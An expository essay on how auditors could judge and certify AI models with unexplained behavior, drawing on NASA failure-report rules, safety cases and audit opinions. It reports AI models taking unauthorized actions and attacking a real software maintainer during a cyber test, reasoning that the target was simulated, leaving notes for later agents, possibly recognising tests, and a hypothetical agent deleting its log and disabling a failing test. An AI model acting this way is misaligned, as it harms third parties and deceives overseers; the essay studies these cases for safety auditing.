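| Rating | Cause | Will the correction prevent a recurrence? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known | Yes |
| 2 | Unknown | Yes |
| 3 | Known | Uncertain |
| 4 | Unknown | Uncertain |

A report gets a "red flag" if the effect is rated 2 or 3 and the second rating is 3 or 4. Fewer than 5% of reports get one. For each red-flag report, the engineers write down the symptom, the cause if they know it, the possible effect on the mission, the correction, and their reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The project manager and the contractor's manager, if there is one, must sign this statement. The project team discusses the report at later formal reviews.

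A failure therefore gets a red flag when its correction is doubtful, whether or not its cause is known, and gets none when the correction is certain to work. This rule suits AI auditors better than EASA's requirement. For example, if the company stores the coding agent's log where the agent has no permission to delete files, the deletions can't recur, whatever caused them, and JPL's engineers would rate that correction a 2.

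However, the scale gives a correction that prevents only the observed symptom a 2 when the cause is unknown, but a 3 when the cause is known and still present. This is a flaw, because engineers could turn an acceptable report into a red flag by learning more about it. If the coding agent deletes logs to hide mistakes, for example, protected storage will stop the deletions, but the agent may hide mistakes in some other way. Auditors should give a 2 only if the correction would be sufficient under every cause they still consider plausible.

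JPL also has people who didn't build the part check the ratings. According to JPL's *Problem/Failure Report Independent Review/Approval*, the project's systems engineers review every report with an unknown cause, and reliability engineers check that everyone applies the ratings consistently. On one mission, this review changed the risk ratings of 25% of the reports that contractors had submitted. About a quarter of the changed reports, or 6% of the total, concerned significant or red-flag problems. An AI developer that rates its own model's unexplained behavior is in the same position as those contractors and probably has at least as much reason to be lenient.

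### When the investigators find no cause

Goddard Space Flight Center, another part of NASA, is stricter about unknown causes. Leitner (2019), in *Guideline for Forming and Operating Failure Review Boards and Anomaly Review Boards*, calls three overlapping kinds of potentially significant problem "red flags": problems whose root cause engineers can't find or can't correct; "unverified failures", which left no traceable evidence beyond the original observation; and "cannot duplicate" problems, which the project can't reproduce with the resources it has.

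Leitner defines a root cause as the point where asking "why" again is no longer meaningful. In one example, a circuit board shut itself down because the current was too high. The current was too high because a crack had made a capacitor lose its insulation. The capacitor had cracked because its ceramic was weak and someone had touched it up by hand with a soldering iron. The root causes were a faulty process at the capacitor's manufacturer and poorly defined rules for hand soldering.

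AI auditors usually have to stop much earlier in such a chain. They might learn that the coding agent deletes its log when the disk is nearly full, and perhaps which circuit is involved. To find out why training produced this behavior, they would need training records or the money to retrain the model, and they often have neither. Their finding would be the equivalent of the cracked capacitor, enough to design a safeguard but not to predict what else the same training has produced.

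In the first few minutes after a failure, investigators can also lose their chance of finding the cause. Leitner tells staff to stop work as soon as they see a failure, record the state of the hardware, software and test environment, and change nothing. Even unplugging a cable may make the failure impossible to reproduce. For an AI agent, the equivalent is to save the full transcript, the exact model version and settings, the files the agent could see, and any summary of earlier work it was using. Auditors who keep only the final output may end up with an unverified failure.

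If the board finds no root cause, Leitner recommends that its report state:

- why the problem is a red flag
- what the board did to investigate it
- which explanations remain possible
- that the board could not do what its charter asked
- what it did find, and any corrections it identified
- whether it is submitting a risk for the project to consider.

The fourth item prevents reporting an undecided question as settled. The last item separates the investigators from the people who accept the risk, since the project's risk board decides how to handle that risk. Leitner recognizes that boards are under pressure to finish when a launch is close, and advises them to decide what to do in the time available based on the remaining risk. Members who disagree with the chair can add a minority report. An AI audit before a product launch could use the same arrangement, with the auditors describing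 the risk and a named executive accepting or rejecting it.

### Two spacecraft with unexplained failures

A project can follow such rules and still accumulate failures that nobody has explained. NASA's Psyche asteroid mission, which JPL manages, missed its 2022 launch date because flight software and testing equipment were late. Before the spacecraft launched in October 2023, an independent review board called for the project to recheck its unverified failures. Rechecking makes sense because engineers may later be able to reproduce a failure with better equipment, or recognize it as an early instance of a problem they have since understood.

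A similar failure came back in Boeing's Starliner capsule. Several thrusters shut down during an uncrewed test flight in May 2022. NASA and Boeing still flew a crewed test in June 2024, and five of the capsule's small thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station. The crew docked, but NASA decided not to risk bringing the two astronauts home in the capsule. It returned empty that September, and the astronauts came back on a SpaceX spacecraft in March 2025. Their planned stay of about a week had lasted about nine months.

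NASA published its investigation in February 2026 and put the flight in its most serious class of mishap. The investigators found that inquiries into earlier thruster problems had often stopped short of the direct cause, and that engineers had applied a fix or accepted the problem as an unexplained anomaly. In JPL's terms, they had treated an uncertain correction as a certain one. The 2022 flight had succeeded despite the failures because the other thrusters made up for them. JPL's rule of ignoring redundancy is meant to stop engineers from taking such a success as a sign that the failure was minor.

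### The Mythos 5 attack and its possible causes

The attack on a real software project during AISI's July 2026 test is one of the best-documented unexplained behaviors of an AI model. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had left internet access open and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the models' full capabilities. On July 28, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Within about an hour, staff stopped every run and isolated the machines.

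AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions, two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run and 17 by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. The pooled rate of 10 in 122 runs therefore understates how often Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. At Mythos 5's own rate, ten runs in a row would show no unauthorized actions only about 10% of the time, compared with 43% at the pooled rate. The 10% figure is rough because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

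AISI's staff and Järviniemi and colleagues examined several explanations for the attack.

**The task looked impossible.** In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made it appear that the agent could succeed only by going outside the task's limits. AISI thinks this contributed to the unauthorized actions, but agents also took such actions in some runs where they had all the information they needed, so correcting the prompt would not have prevented them all.

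**The agent's notes were misleading.** An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. Here, the summaries described real people with words such as "persona" and "sim". Järviniemi and colleagues replaced this wording with neutral and accurate descriptions in all their replays, and Mythos 5 still attacked. The wording may have made the original attack more likely, but it wasn't necessary for the attack.

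**The agent lacked evidence that the maintainer was real.** The researchers tested this by editing the summary. They ran 225 replays per model, 25 at each of nine levels from no edits to 16 edits. The edits improved Mythos 5's answers to direct questions but didn't reduce its attacks. In the replays with all 16 edits, the researchers also asked about the maintainer after every turn. The longer Mythos 5 had been working, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this.

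Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 often pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers' projects have one. It also treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, though the year was 2026. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. All of them also favored the conclusion that would let the model carry on with its plan, which the researchers call "motivated reasoning".

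**The behavior was not peculiar to Mythos 5.** Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in replays even though, when asked separately, they said it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and actions in just three models. In their 100 simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and Opus 5 in 1%. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated.

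These experiments ruled out several simple explanations but didn't establish the cause. "Motivated reasoning" describes a pattern in what the model writes without explaining what in the model produces it. The idea that training rewarded this pattern is still a hypothesis. The researchers also relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, and they acknowledge that they don't know how to verify either.

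The four break-ins that Anthropic found in its own models' transcripts are another clue to the cause. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning in one of these tests was biased in the same direction as in AISI's testing. AISI had opened internet access on purpose, so a false statement about access can't be the common cause. The same pattern under different conditions makes it more likely that the problem is in the model rather than in one badly configured test.

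### How engineers would classify the attack

Under EASA's rules, the attack would be a "significant" problem. AISI's new network controls would count as a mitigation for its own tests, but Anthropic couldn't rely on them when judging how the model would behave elsewhere. Under Goddard's definitions, the attack would get a red flag because nobody knows its root cause, even though it is neither an unverified failure nor a "cannot duplicate". AISI has the transcripts, and the researchers reproduced the attack many times in simulation.

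The effect would be a 3 on JPL's scale, even though the attack failed because a human maintainer refused the malicious code. JPL's engineers would ignore that refusal when rating the effect, just as they ignore a second radio. AISI notes that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the attempts.

The second rating depends on the correction. If the correction is a test network with no route to the internet, the rating could be a 2, because engineers can check the network by conventional means and a blocked connection works whatever the agent concludes. If AISI instead relied on instructions to the agent, the rating would be a 4, because even a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" didn't stop every attack.

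A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning would also get a 4. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic thinks one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in an earlier incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. The monitor would have failed for the same reason as the model. A monitor that checks only actions, such as attempts to create accounts on outside websites, would not depend on that reasoning.

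Practical obstacles aren't a reliable safeguard either. When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack in the 100 scenarios, its stated reason was usually an obstacle, such as a check for human users when it tried to create an account. Opus 5's stated reason was mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. A rate measured for Mythos 5 where attacks are difficult could therefore underestimate the rate where they are easy.

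Another possible correction is to replace the model with its successor, Mythos 5.1. JPL requires a corrected part to pass the test it failed, and Mythos 5.1 comes close to passing, with attempts in 0.3% of runs. But Mythos 5.1 may have recognized the test, which a spacecraft part can't do. The correction is uncertain until the model also behaves well in tests it doesn't recognize, so the rating would again be a 4.

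Auditors could therefore sign a statement that agents in AISI's closed test network can't reach outside computers, if engineers have verified the network. They couldn't sign one that Mythos 5 stays within the limits of its task, because the July test has already refuted that claim, and explaining the cause later wouldn't change this.

### A decision table for unexplained behavior

Auditors can combine these methods by considering five things about each unexplained behavior.

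Auditors first rate the behavior's severity, which is the worst effect it could have in any approved use, under any cause that is still plausible. They ignore safeguards at this point, as JPL does, and treat an undetermined effect as serious, as EASA does. They then check whether the behavior could plausibly have the same cause as another anomaly. If it could, both get the higher of the two severity ratings.

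Next, they check whether they can reproduce the behavior, because otherwise they can't show that a correction works. They also look for a trigger, meaning a condition that makes the behavior appear when added and disappear when removed. Knowing the trigger may be enough to design a safeguard, even if the cause remains unknown. Finally, they check for an independent mitigation, which must work whatever the cause is, without depending on the model's reasoning or cooperation, and must be in place wherever customers will use the model.

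| Severity, including linked behaviors | Reproducible? | Trigger known? | Independent mitigation? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Yes or no | Yes or no | Not required | Accept if the frequency is within the tolerable rate |
| Serious | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accept for the uses that the mitigation covers |
| Serious | Yes | No | Yes | Accept for those uses if a named manager signs for the remaining risk |
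| Serious | No | No | Yes | As above, and watch for recurrences in use |
| Serious | Yes | Yes | No | Don't sign until a correction passes new tests, with and without the trigger |
| Serious | Yes or no | No | No | Don't sign |

An "accept" decision covers one behavior at a time. Many accepted behaviors may together pose too much risk, so auditors also have to judge the whole set.

The auditors first consider how serious the log deletions are. They can't yet tell whether the agent was freeing up disk space or hiding mistakes, so they treat the deletions as serious. They also note that the deletions may be related to the run in which the agent switched off a failing test, since that might be a second way of hiding mistakes.

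They then replay each of the two runs 44 times from just before the deletion. The agent deletes its log in 5 of the 88 replays, so the behavior is reproducible. In both original runs the disk was nearly full, as it was in only 30 of the 3,000 runs. If disk space had nothing to do with the deletions, the chance of both falling among those 30 runs would be about 1 in 10,000. But the auditors noticed this pattern after the fact and might have noticed many others, so they test it with 88 more replays in which the disk has plenty of space. The agent doesn't delete its log in any of them. If disk space made no difference, all five deletions would occur in the replays with a nearly full disk only about 3% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that a nearly full disk is a trigger.

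The company proposes four safeguards:

- It could instruct the agent never to delete its log, but this depends on the agent's cooperation.
- A second model could read the agent's reasoning and raise an alarm, but plausible excuses in that reasoning might mislead it.
- Ordinary software could refuse to start the agent when the disk is nearly full. This doesn't depend on the agent, but the disk could fill up during a run, and there may be other triggers.
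- The company could write the log to storage where the agent has no permission to delete files. This works for every trigger and every motive.

Only the last of these counts as an independent mitigation, and the auditors shouldn't sign without it. If it is in place, they can accept the deletions for customers whose logs go to the protected storage and support the claim that those customers will have a complete log. They still can't claim that the agent tries to delete its log in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, because two deletions in 3,000 runs don't settle whether the rate is that low.

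The protected log doesn't stop the agent from switching off a test, so the auditors need to decide on that behavior separately. Suppose 44 replays of the run don't reproduce it and the auditors find no trigger. They treat it as serious because it may be linked to hiding mistakes. If the company runs customers' tests on a separate server whose settings the agent can't change, the auditors can accept the behavior once a manager has signed off on the remaining risk. The company should then watch for further attempts. Without such a server, the auditors shouldn't approve the agent for customers who rely on those tests to catch its mistakes.

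## Safety cases: when remaining doubts permit acceptance

Even if the auditors can accept each unexplained behavior on its own, they still have to decide whether to approve the coding agent as a whole. They must base that decision on test results, a hazard list, estimates of what they missed and a few accepted anomalies. In several industries, engineers do this by writing a safety case, in which they use the evidence to argue that the system is safe enough for its use.

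The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Offshore oil companies followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. The regulator sets safety goals, and the company must show how it meets them. This suits industries that change faster than regulators can write detailed rules.

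### Claims, argument and evidence

Suppose the company has moved the coding agent's log to protected storage. The auditors want to support the claim that customers will have a complete record of the agent's commands, so they divide it into three smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The logging software records every command before the agent runs it | Tests derived from the software's requirements |
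| Nothing on the customer's machine can change or delete the record | The engineers' check of the permission system |
| The storage keeps what it receives | The supplier's failure statistics |

The argument is that these three claims are enough because an entry can be missing only if the software never wrote it, something on the customer's machine removed it, or the storage lost it. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a condition a side-claim, and it needs its own support. This one is false because a storage administrator could also delete entries by mistake. The auditors must add a claim about administrators or narrow the main claim.

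As with test coverage, they have to argue from what they measured to what they want to know. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armor to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. Abraham Wald, who also invented the sequential probability ratio test, advised putting the armor where the returning planes had the fewest holes, because planes with heavy engine damage hadn't come back. An auditor who looked for misbehavior only in the logs that the coding agent had kept would likewise miss any evidence in the logs it hadn't kept.

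To weigh a piece of evidence E for a claim C, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest measures such as

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ],

which compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. If a model recognizes a test and behaves well because of it, clean runs are about equally likely whether or not it is safe in use. The ratio is then close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, and the clean runs have almost no weight. After many clean runs, another one is no surprise, so the auditors would learn more from a different kind of evidence.

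### When no remaining doubt would change the decision

Bloomfield and Rushby call their method for building and judging safety cases Assurance 2.0. Its "stopping condition" is indefeasibility, which means the people responsible have considered all credible objections thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that could change the decision. They don't have to eliminate every doubt, but they must know which doubts remain and why these don't matter.

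The method also requires that the smaller claims, together with the side-claim, logically guarantee the larger one. If they only "strongly suggest" it, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that a claim is missing or the reasoning is wrong, and either could hide a safety flaw.

Developers and reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a step might be wrong. A reviewer may start with only a feeling that the log might be incomplete. The reviewer attaches this doubt to the claim about recording, and that claim and the main claim above it then count as unsupported. The next step is to make the doubt precise enough to investigate. For instance, if the agent put ten commands in a script and ran it, the log might show only the script's name.

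An engineer has the agent run such a script and reads the log. If the log contains all ten commands, the engineer has refuted the defeater, and the argument is unchanged. The auditors keep a record of the objection so that later reviewers don't have to repeat the work.

If the log shows only the script's name, the defeater is sustained and the safety case needs repair. The company could record commands at the operating-system level, or the auditors could narrow the claim to commands that the agent issues directly. The auditors then check that the objection no longer applies.

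If the flaw is real but insignificant, the auditors can also knowingly accept it as a residual doubt, but they have to justify doing so. For example, the log might leave out a command that only displays the time.

A defeater remains unresolved if the audit runs out of time. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it couldn't rule out that the AI model reading the records had misled its investigators. Under Assurance 2.0, any conclusion that depended on the model's reading would remain unsupported. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) therefore lets assessors conclude that a case is "insufficient to make a judgment", which corresponds to leaving a claim undecided.

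### Why ten doubts may pass and a hundred may not

For each residual doubt, the auditors consider how likely they are to have misjudged it and the worst that could happen if they have. Bloomfield and Rushby grade the resulting risk against a threshold of concern:

| Grade | Meaning | Example for the complete log | May it remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt is above the threshold | The agent may be able to find the administrator's password | No |
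| Minor | Each doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | A person dismissed a warning about the logging software as a false alarm | Only as part of a manageable set |
| Manageable | A set of minor doubts is below the threshold in number and combined severity | There are ten such warnings | Yes |
| Negligible | Even many similar doubts stay below the threshold | A tool criticizes the layout of the code | Yes |

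The warnings in the table come from a static analyzer, a tool that checks code without running it. When the tool can't determine whether something is a fault, a person has to decide and may be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby write about the number of such doubts: "10 might be OK, but not 100".

Suppose reviewers wrongly dismiss 1 warning in 500, and the auditors will accept a 5% chance that a real fault remains. With ten warnings, the chance that the reviewers wrongly dismissed at least one is about 2%. With a hundred, it is about 18%, so the auditors would need a better tool or a different kind of analysis.

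The coding agent's anomalies can add up in the same way. Six kinds of failure appeared only once each, and even if each is minor, together they affect about 1 run in 500. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same problem in self-driving cars, whose vision systems can misread scenes for many reasons that are each rare but together cause frequent failures.

### How confidence combines

Auditors may also want a number for their confidence in the whole argument. Suppose a conclusion requires ten claims to be true, and the auditors are 99% confident in each. The chance that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of the ten doubts, so their confidence in the conclusion is at least

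1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.90.

This worst-case bound holds no matter how the claims depend on one another. If they are independent, the auditors can instead multiply the ten confidences, which gives 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. With a hundred such claims, the product falls to 37% and the worst-case bound falls to zero.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both calculations, but in 2025 they stopped recommending them for general use. The results are very low for any large argument and hardly depend on how the argument works. Deleting evidence can even raise the calculated confidence, because both rules count every additional claim as another possible error, although people often add a claim to give a second reason for the same conclusion.

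In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby instead choose the calculation according to how the smaller claims support the larger one. They give an example with three claims, held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

| How the three claims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and nobody knows how they depend on one another | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 1 | 55% |
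| All must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply the confidence in each, given the earlier ones (90%, 89% and 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers a separate and equally important part of the problem | Take the average | 85% |
| The strongest covers everything the others do | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each is an independent reason for the whole conclusion | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 1 | 99.7% |

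The auditors then multiply the result by their confidence in the side-claim. Suppose testing makes them 95% confident that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis makes them 90% confident. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives a combined doubt of 0.5%, or 99.5% confidence. But if they are only 90% confident in the side-claim that the two methods are independent and sufficient, the result drops to about 89.5%, which is lower than their confidence from testing alone.

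Auditors of AI models should therefore be reluctant to use the last row of the table. A simulated deployment and a red-teaming exercise are not independent reasons for trusting a model if it recognizes both as tests, because both can then mislead for the same reason. In that case, the second test may add nothing, and the auditors should use the higher of the two confidences.

Averaging can also hide a serious problem. If an audit gives 20 hazards equal weight, with 99% confidence about 19 of them and 10% about the last, the average is still almost 95%. Graydon and Holloway raised this objection against earlier methods. Bloomfield and Rushby answer it by allowing calculations only after assessors have judged the argument logically sound. Assessors would not accept a claim held with 10% confidence, so the case would fail before anyone took an average. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the numbers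 useful for comparing arguments and finding weak points, but attach little importance to their absolute values.

Comparing numbers can still help auditors decide where to work next. Suppose the chance of a serious incident in a year is 1 in 10,000 if the safety case is right and 1 in 10 if it is wrong. With 95% confidence in the case, Bloomfield and Rushby's formula for the overall risk gives

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.005,

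or about 1 in 200. Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If further testing reduced the first figure to 1 in 100,000, the total would barely change. If reviewers found and repaired a weakness in the argument, and this raised confidence to 99%, the total would fall to about 1 in 900.

### Whether unexplained behavior can be a residual doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote mainly about systems that their engineers understand almost completely, such as flight controls and nuclear power plants. In their 2022 report, they warn that writing a safety case for an existing AI system may be infeasible, because the system has no design that could give reasons to believe it is safe. The alternative is to build the AI system into a larger one whose safety depends on it little or not at all.

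Auditors can accept an unexplained behavior as a residual doubt only if they can limit its worst consequences without knowing its cause. Whether this is possible depends on what the safety case claims.

Protected storage keeps the coding agent's log complete whatever the reason for the deletions, unless the agent gets around the protection. It may try to do so if it is hiding mistakes, so the engineers should test the permission system against deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

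The auditors can't support the claim that the agent reports its mistakes honestly. The same two deletions raise a significant doubt here because they bear directly on the claim, and because nobody can limit the harm that a dishonest agent might do in other ways.

Suppose the agent also sometimes renames a file for no apparent reason. If the customer's software keeps the old version and a person approves every change, this could be a minor doubt. An unexplained behavior can therefore be a residual doubt when a safeguard limits the harm regardless of the behavior's cause.

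Unexplained good behavior can be a greater obstacle. Auditors can conclude from Mythos 5.1's good record in AISI's simulations that attacks will also be rare in use only if they assume that the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test. Nobody knows whether it does. Bloomfield and Rushby write that a doubt about whether smaller claims guarantee a larger one can't be residual, and that someone has to investigate and eliminate it. Under this rule, the auditors couldn't accept the doubt, however low the measured rate of attacks.

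Whether a remaining doubt permits acceptance also depends on the kind of safety argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early framework for advanced AI with four categories of argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains three kinds: the system is unable to cause the harm, it is able but its developers control it, or it is able but trustworthy. A serious unexplained behavior does the most damage to an argument from trustworthiness. An argument from control can still hold if the controls work whatever the cause of the behavior, as with the protected log. When the argument is from inability, auditors should worry about unexplained failures at dangerous tasks, because the model may be underperforming deliberately.

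### Assurance 2.0 applied to a frontier model

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a published template for arguing that an advanced AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One part covers new kinds of AI-enabled attacks. The company can't test whether its model could carry out such an attack, so it promises to take the model offline within seven days of the first one. It allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down.

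Counting the evidence and side-claims for these steps, this small part of the argument has seven elements. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in the seven-day limit would require about 99.3% confidence in each element. They considered that extremely hard to achieve, and the complete safety case would have many more elements.

Their illustrative figures were much lower, at 48% for detection, 81% for revision and 56% for shutdown. Multiplying these gives about 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example with their new method and got the same answer, because each step depends on the one before, so multiplying is correct. The new method removes some artificial pessimism, but it can't raise confidence in a plan with three doubtful steps that all have to succeed.

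Barrett and colleagues also suggest how to choose which defeater to investigate first. They add the probability that a defeater is right to the confidence the team would gain by refuting it, then divide by the effort required. Their example compares evidence that past attacks went unnoticed for weeks with evidence that managers under pressure had not followed shutdown procedures. The first scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38, and the second 0.85, so the team should start with the first. Multiplying the probability by the gain would make more sense than adding them, because a sum can give a likely but unimportant doubt a high score, although the order in this example would be the same.

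The researchers used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities of defeaters. For seven of the eight defeaters in the template, the estimates were between 62% and 73%. They changed little when the researchers repeated the procedure ten times, but that doesn't show they were accurate. They were also too similar to show which of the seven defeaters mattered most.

Barrett and colleagues also found a problem that more careful estimates wouldn't solve. The company relies on monitoring because it can't foresee new kinds of attack. If the auditors accept a residual doubt about the monitoring, Assurance 2.0 requires them to assess how likely and how harmful a missed attack would be, but nobody can do this for an attack nobody has foreseen. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. A second backup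 would help the coding agent's customers somewhat, even with failures missing from the hazard list.

### Residual risk in developers' own documents

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies. They add that developers implicitly accept residual risk when they release a model and publish its safety documents.

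One example from Feakins and colleagues is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method called deliberative alignment could reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the remaining scheming may be a residual risk that the developer accepts.

Under Assurance 2.0, the developer would have to show that even the worst scheming runs could do little harm, which is difficult when the model hides what it is trying to do. A low rate of scheming wouldn't be enough, because at a million runs a day, a rate just under 1% could still mean almost 10,000 scheming runs daily.

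### Whether safety cases encourage stopping too early

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, object that AI researchers write safety cases mainly for release. In their view, such a case amounts to a claim that the developer tested the finished model and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and tests before release are only one step. For an AI model, they want the case to begin with decisions about training and continue until the developer withdraws the model from use.

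Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview supports their objection, since the most concerning behaviors appeared only after the 24-hour review. Evidence from training could also help explain behavior such as Mythos 5's attack. But a record of careful training decisions would be weaker evidence for a model than design records are for an engine. Engineers can explain how a thicker turbine blade prevents a fracture, but developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect behavior in unfamiliar situations.

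Feakins and colleagues also recommend a British rule for deciding how much risk reduction is enough. Developers must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they may stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues think the rule helps when even a tiny chance of an existential catastrophe would make the calculated risk infinite. But it has the same weakness as weighing the cost of each further test against the expected loss, because the developer can stop only after someone has set a limit on the loss.

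Bowen and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. Feakins and colleagues quote them as arguing that under British military standards from 1997, evaluations need only confirm "a single compelling safety case", after which "testing can stop". A developer could then base its safety case on the model either with or without safeguards, and never test the other version. Bowen and colleagues want companies to test the model without safeguards for dangerous capabilities, check that the protected model refuses dangerous requests, and measure how easily someone can get around the safeguards.

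Feakins and colleagues reply that this misreads the military requirements, because safety engineers continue to evaluate a system until it goes out of service. That answers the objection to safety cases in principle, but a company can still write a bad one. Reporting results both with and without safeguards would make a bad safety case easier to notice. For example, the coding agent's auditors should report both that it deleted its log in 2 of 3,000 runs without protected storage and that it couldn't delete the log with protected storage, so that customers know how much depends on the protection.

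Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" (quoted in Feakins and colleagues) and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. He worries that people who have to argue that a model is safe will find it harder to notice that it isn't. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), he adds that known methods are unlikely to provide enough evidence to rule out scheming. A company under pressure to release a model might write a persuasive case anyway.

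Barrett and colleagues share the worry about bias and propose appointing challengers, first within the company and then outside it, to find flaws in the case. They compare this to a trial, in which the defense lawyer and the prosecutor are both biased but the court can learn from their dispute. In one example, outside reviewers of a missile defense system discovered that it could launch by accident. The comparison holds only if the challengers have enough access and time, and METR's investigators had just six days at OpenAI.

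It is unclear whether such challenges reliably correct the bias. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as regulation, and that industries adopt them mainly because they seem sensible. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, a review showed how a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety. AI companies could collect better evidence by adapting the tests with planted flaws. They could put known errors into safety cases, such as a missing hazard or a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, and count how many the reviewers find before signing.

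## What the certificate should say and what reopens the investigation

Most customers, insurers and regulators will read the certificate but not the safety case behind it. If it reads "the coding agent passed its safety audit", they can't know that the agent twice deleted its log, or that the auditors approved it only for use with protected storage. The auditors therefore have to state the limits of their result in the certificate itself.

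### What to write down

The certificate needs a claim precise enough to be proven false. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardized claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Auditors who get only a general assurance from the developer have to write the claim themselves.

Auditors also have to identify what they tested, and a product name isn't enough. Brundage and colleagues point out that a system's behavior depends on its instructions, filters, tools and memory, all of which a company can change without changing the model. Companies also run several versions at once, including internal ones with broader permissions, so a correct audit of the best-behaved version can still mislead people about the others. The certificate should give the exact version, its settings and the permitted use.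 Auditors should check that customers get that version, because providers have sometimes switched evaluators to a weaker model at busy times without telling them.

The certificate should state the error level next to the claim it applies to. In the coding agent's audit, the 5% applies to the test of how often the agent deletes its log, but not to the engineers' check of the permission system. Under "access", the auditors should list what they saw, what they asked for and didn't get, and why. Under "methods", they should state how well each method works. They should write "found 16 of 20 planted behaviors" rather than "extensive red-teaming", so that readers can judge how much to trust a clean result.

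For each unexplained behavior, the certificate should give its frequency, any known trigger, the safeguard, the person who accepted the remaining risk, and the evidence that would establish its cause. It also needs an expiry date. Cotra thinks it is hard to put confident limits on the risk of losing control of AI even for the next few months, so a certificate about that risk should expire quickly. A claim that depends on a permission system can last longer if nobody changes the system.

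The lead auditor should sign the certificate by name. Brundage and colleagues cite research finding that this requirement improved financial audits. If the company publishes only a summary, they want the auditor to attest that the summary is fair.

### Four verdicts from financial auditing

Financial auditors have four standard opinions, which correspond fairly well to the ways a safety audit can end:

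| Opinion | Meaning in a financial audit | Equivalent in a safety audit |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all important respects | The evidence supports the claim |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a specific, contained error or gap in the evidence | The evidence supports the claim except for specific uses or behaviors |
| Adverse | Errors are so serious and widespread that the accounts as a whole are wrong | The evidence refutes the claim |
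| Disclaimer | The auditors couldn't get enough evidence, and the gap could affect the accounts as a whole | The claim remains undecided |

If auditors ran out of time, they should usually give a disclaimer of opinion. The coding agent's auditors should give one on the claim that the agent deletes its log in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, because two deletions in 3,000 runs neither support nor refute it. A qualified opinion fits if the missing evidence concerns only part of the claim. For example, the auditors might support a claim about damage to customers' files, except as it applies to backups, which they never tested.

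Under international auditing standards, a shortage of time or money doesn't in itself justify skipping a necessary procedure or settling for weak evidence. Safety auditors could adopt the same rule.

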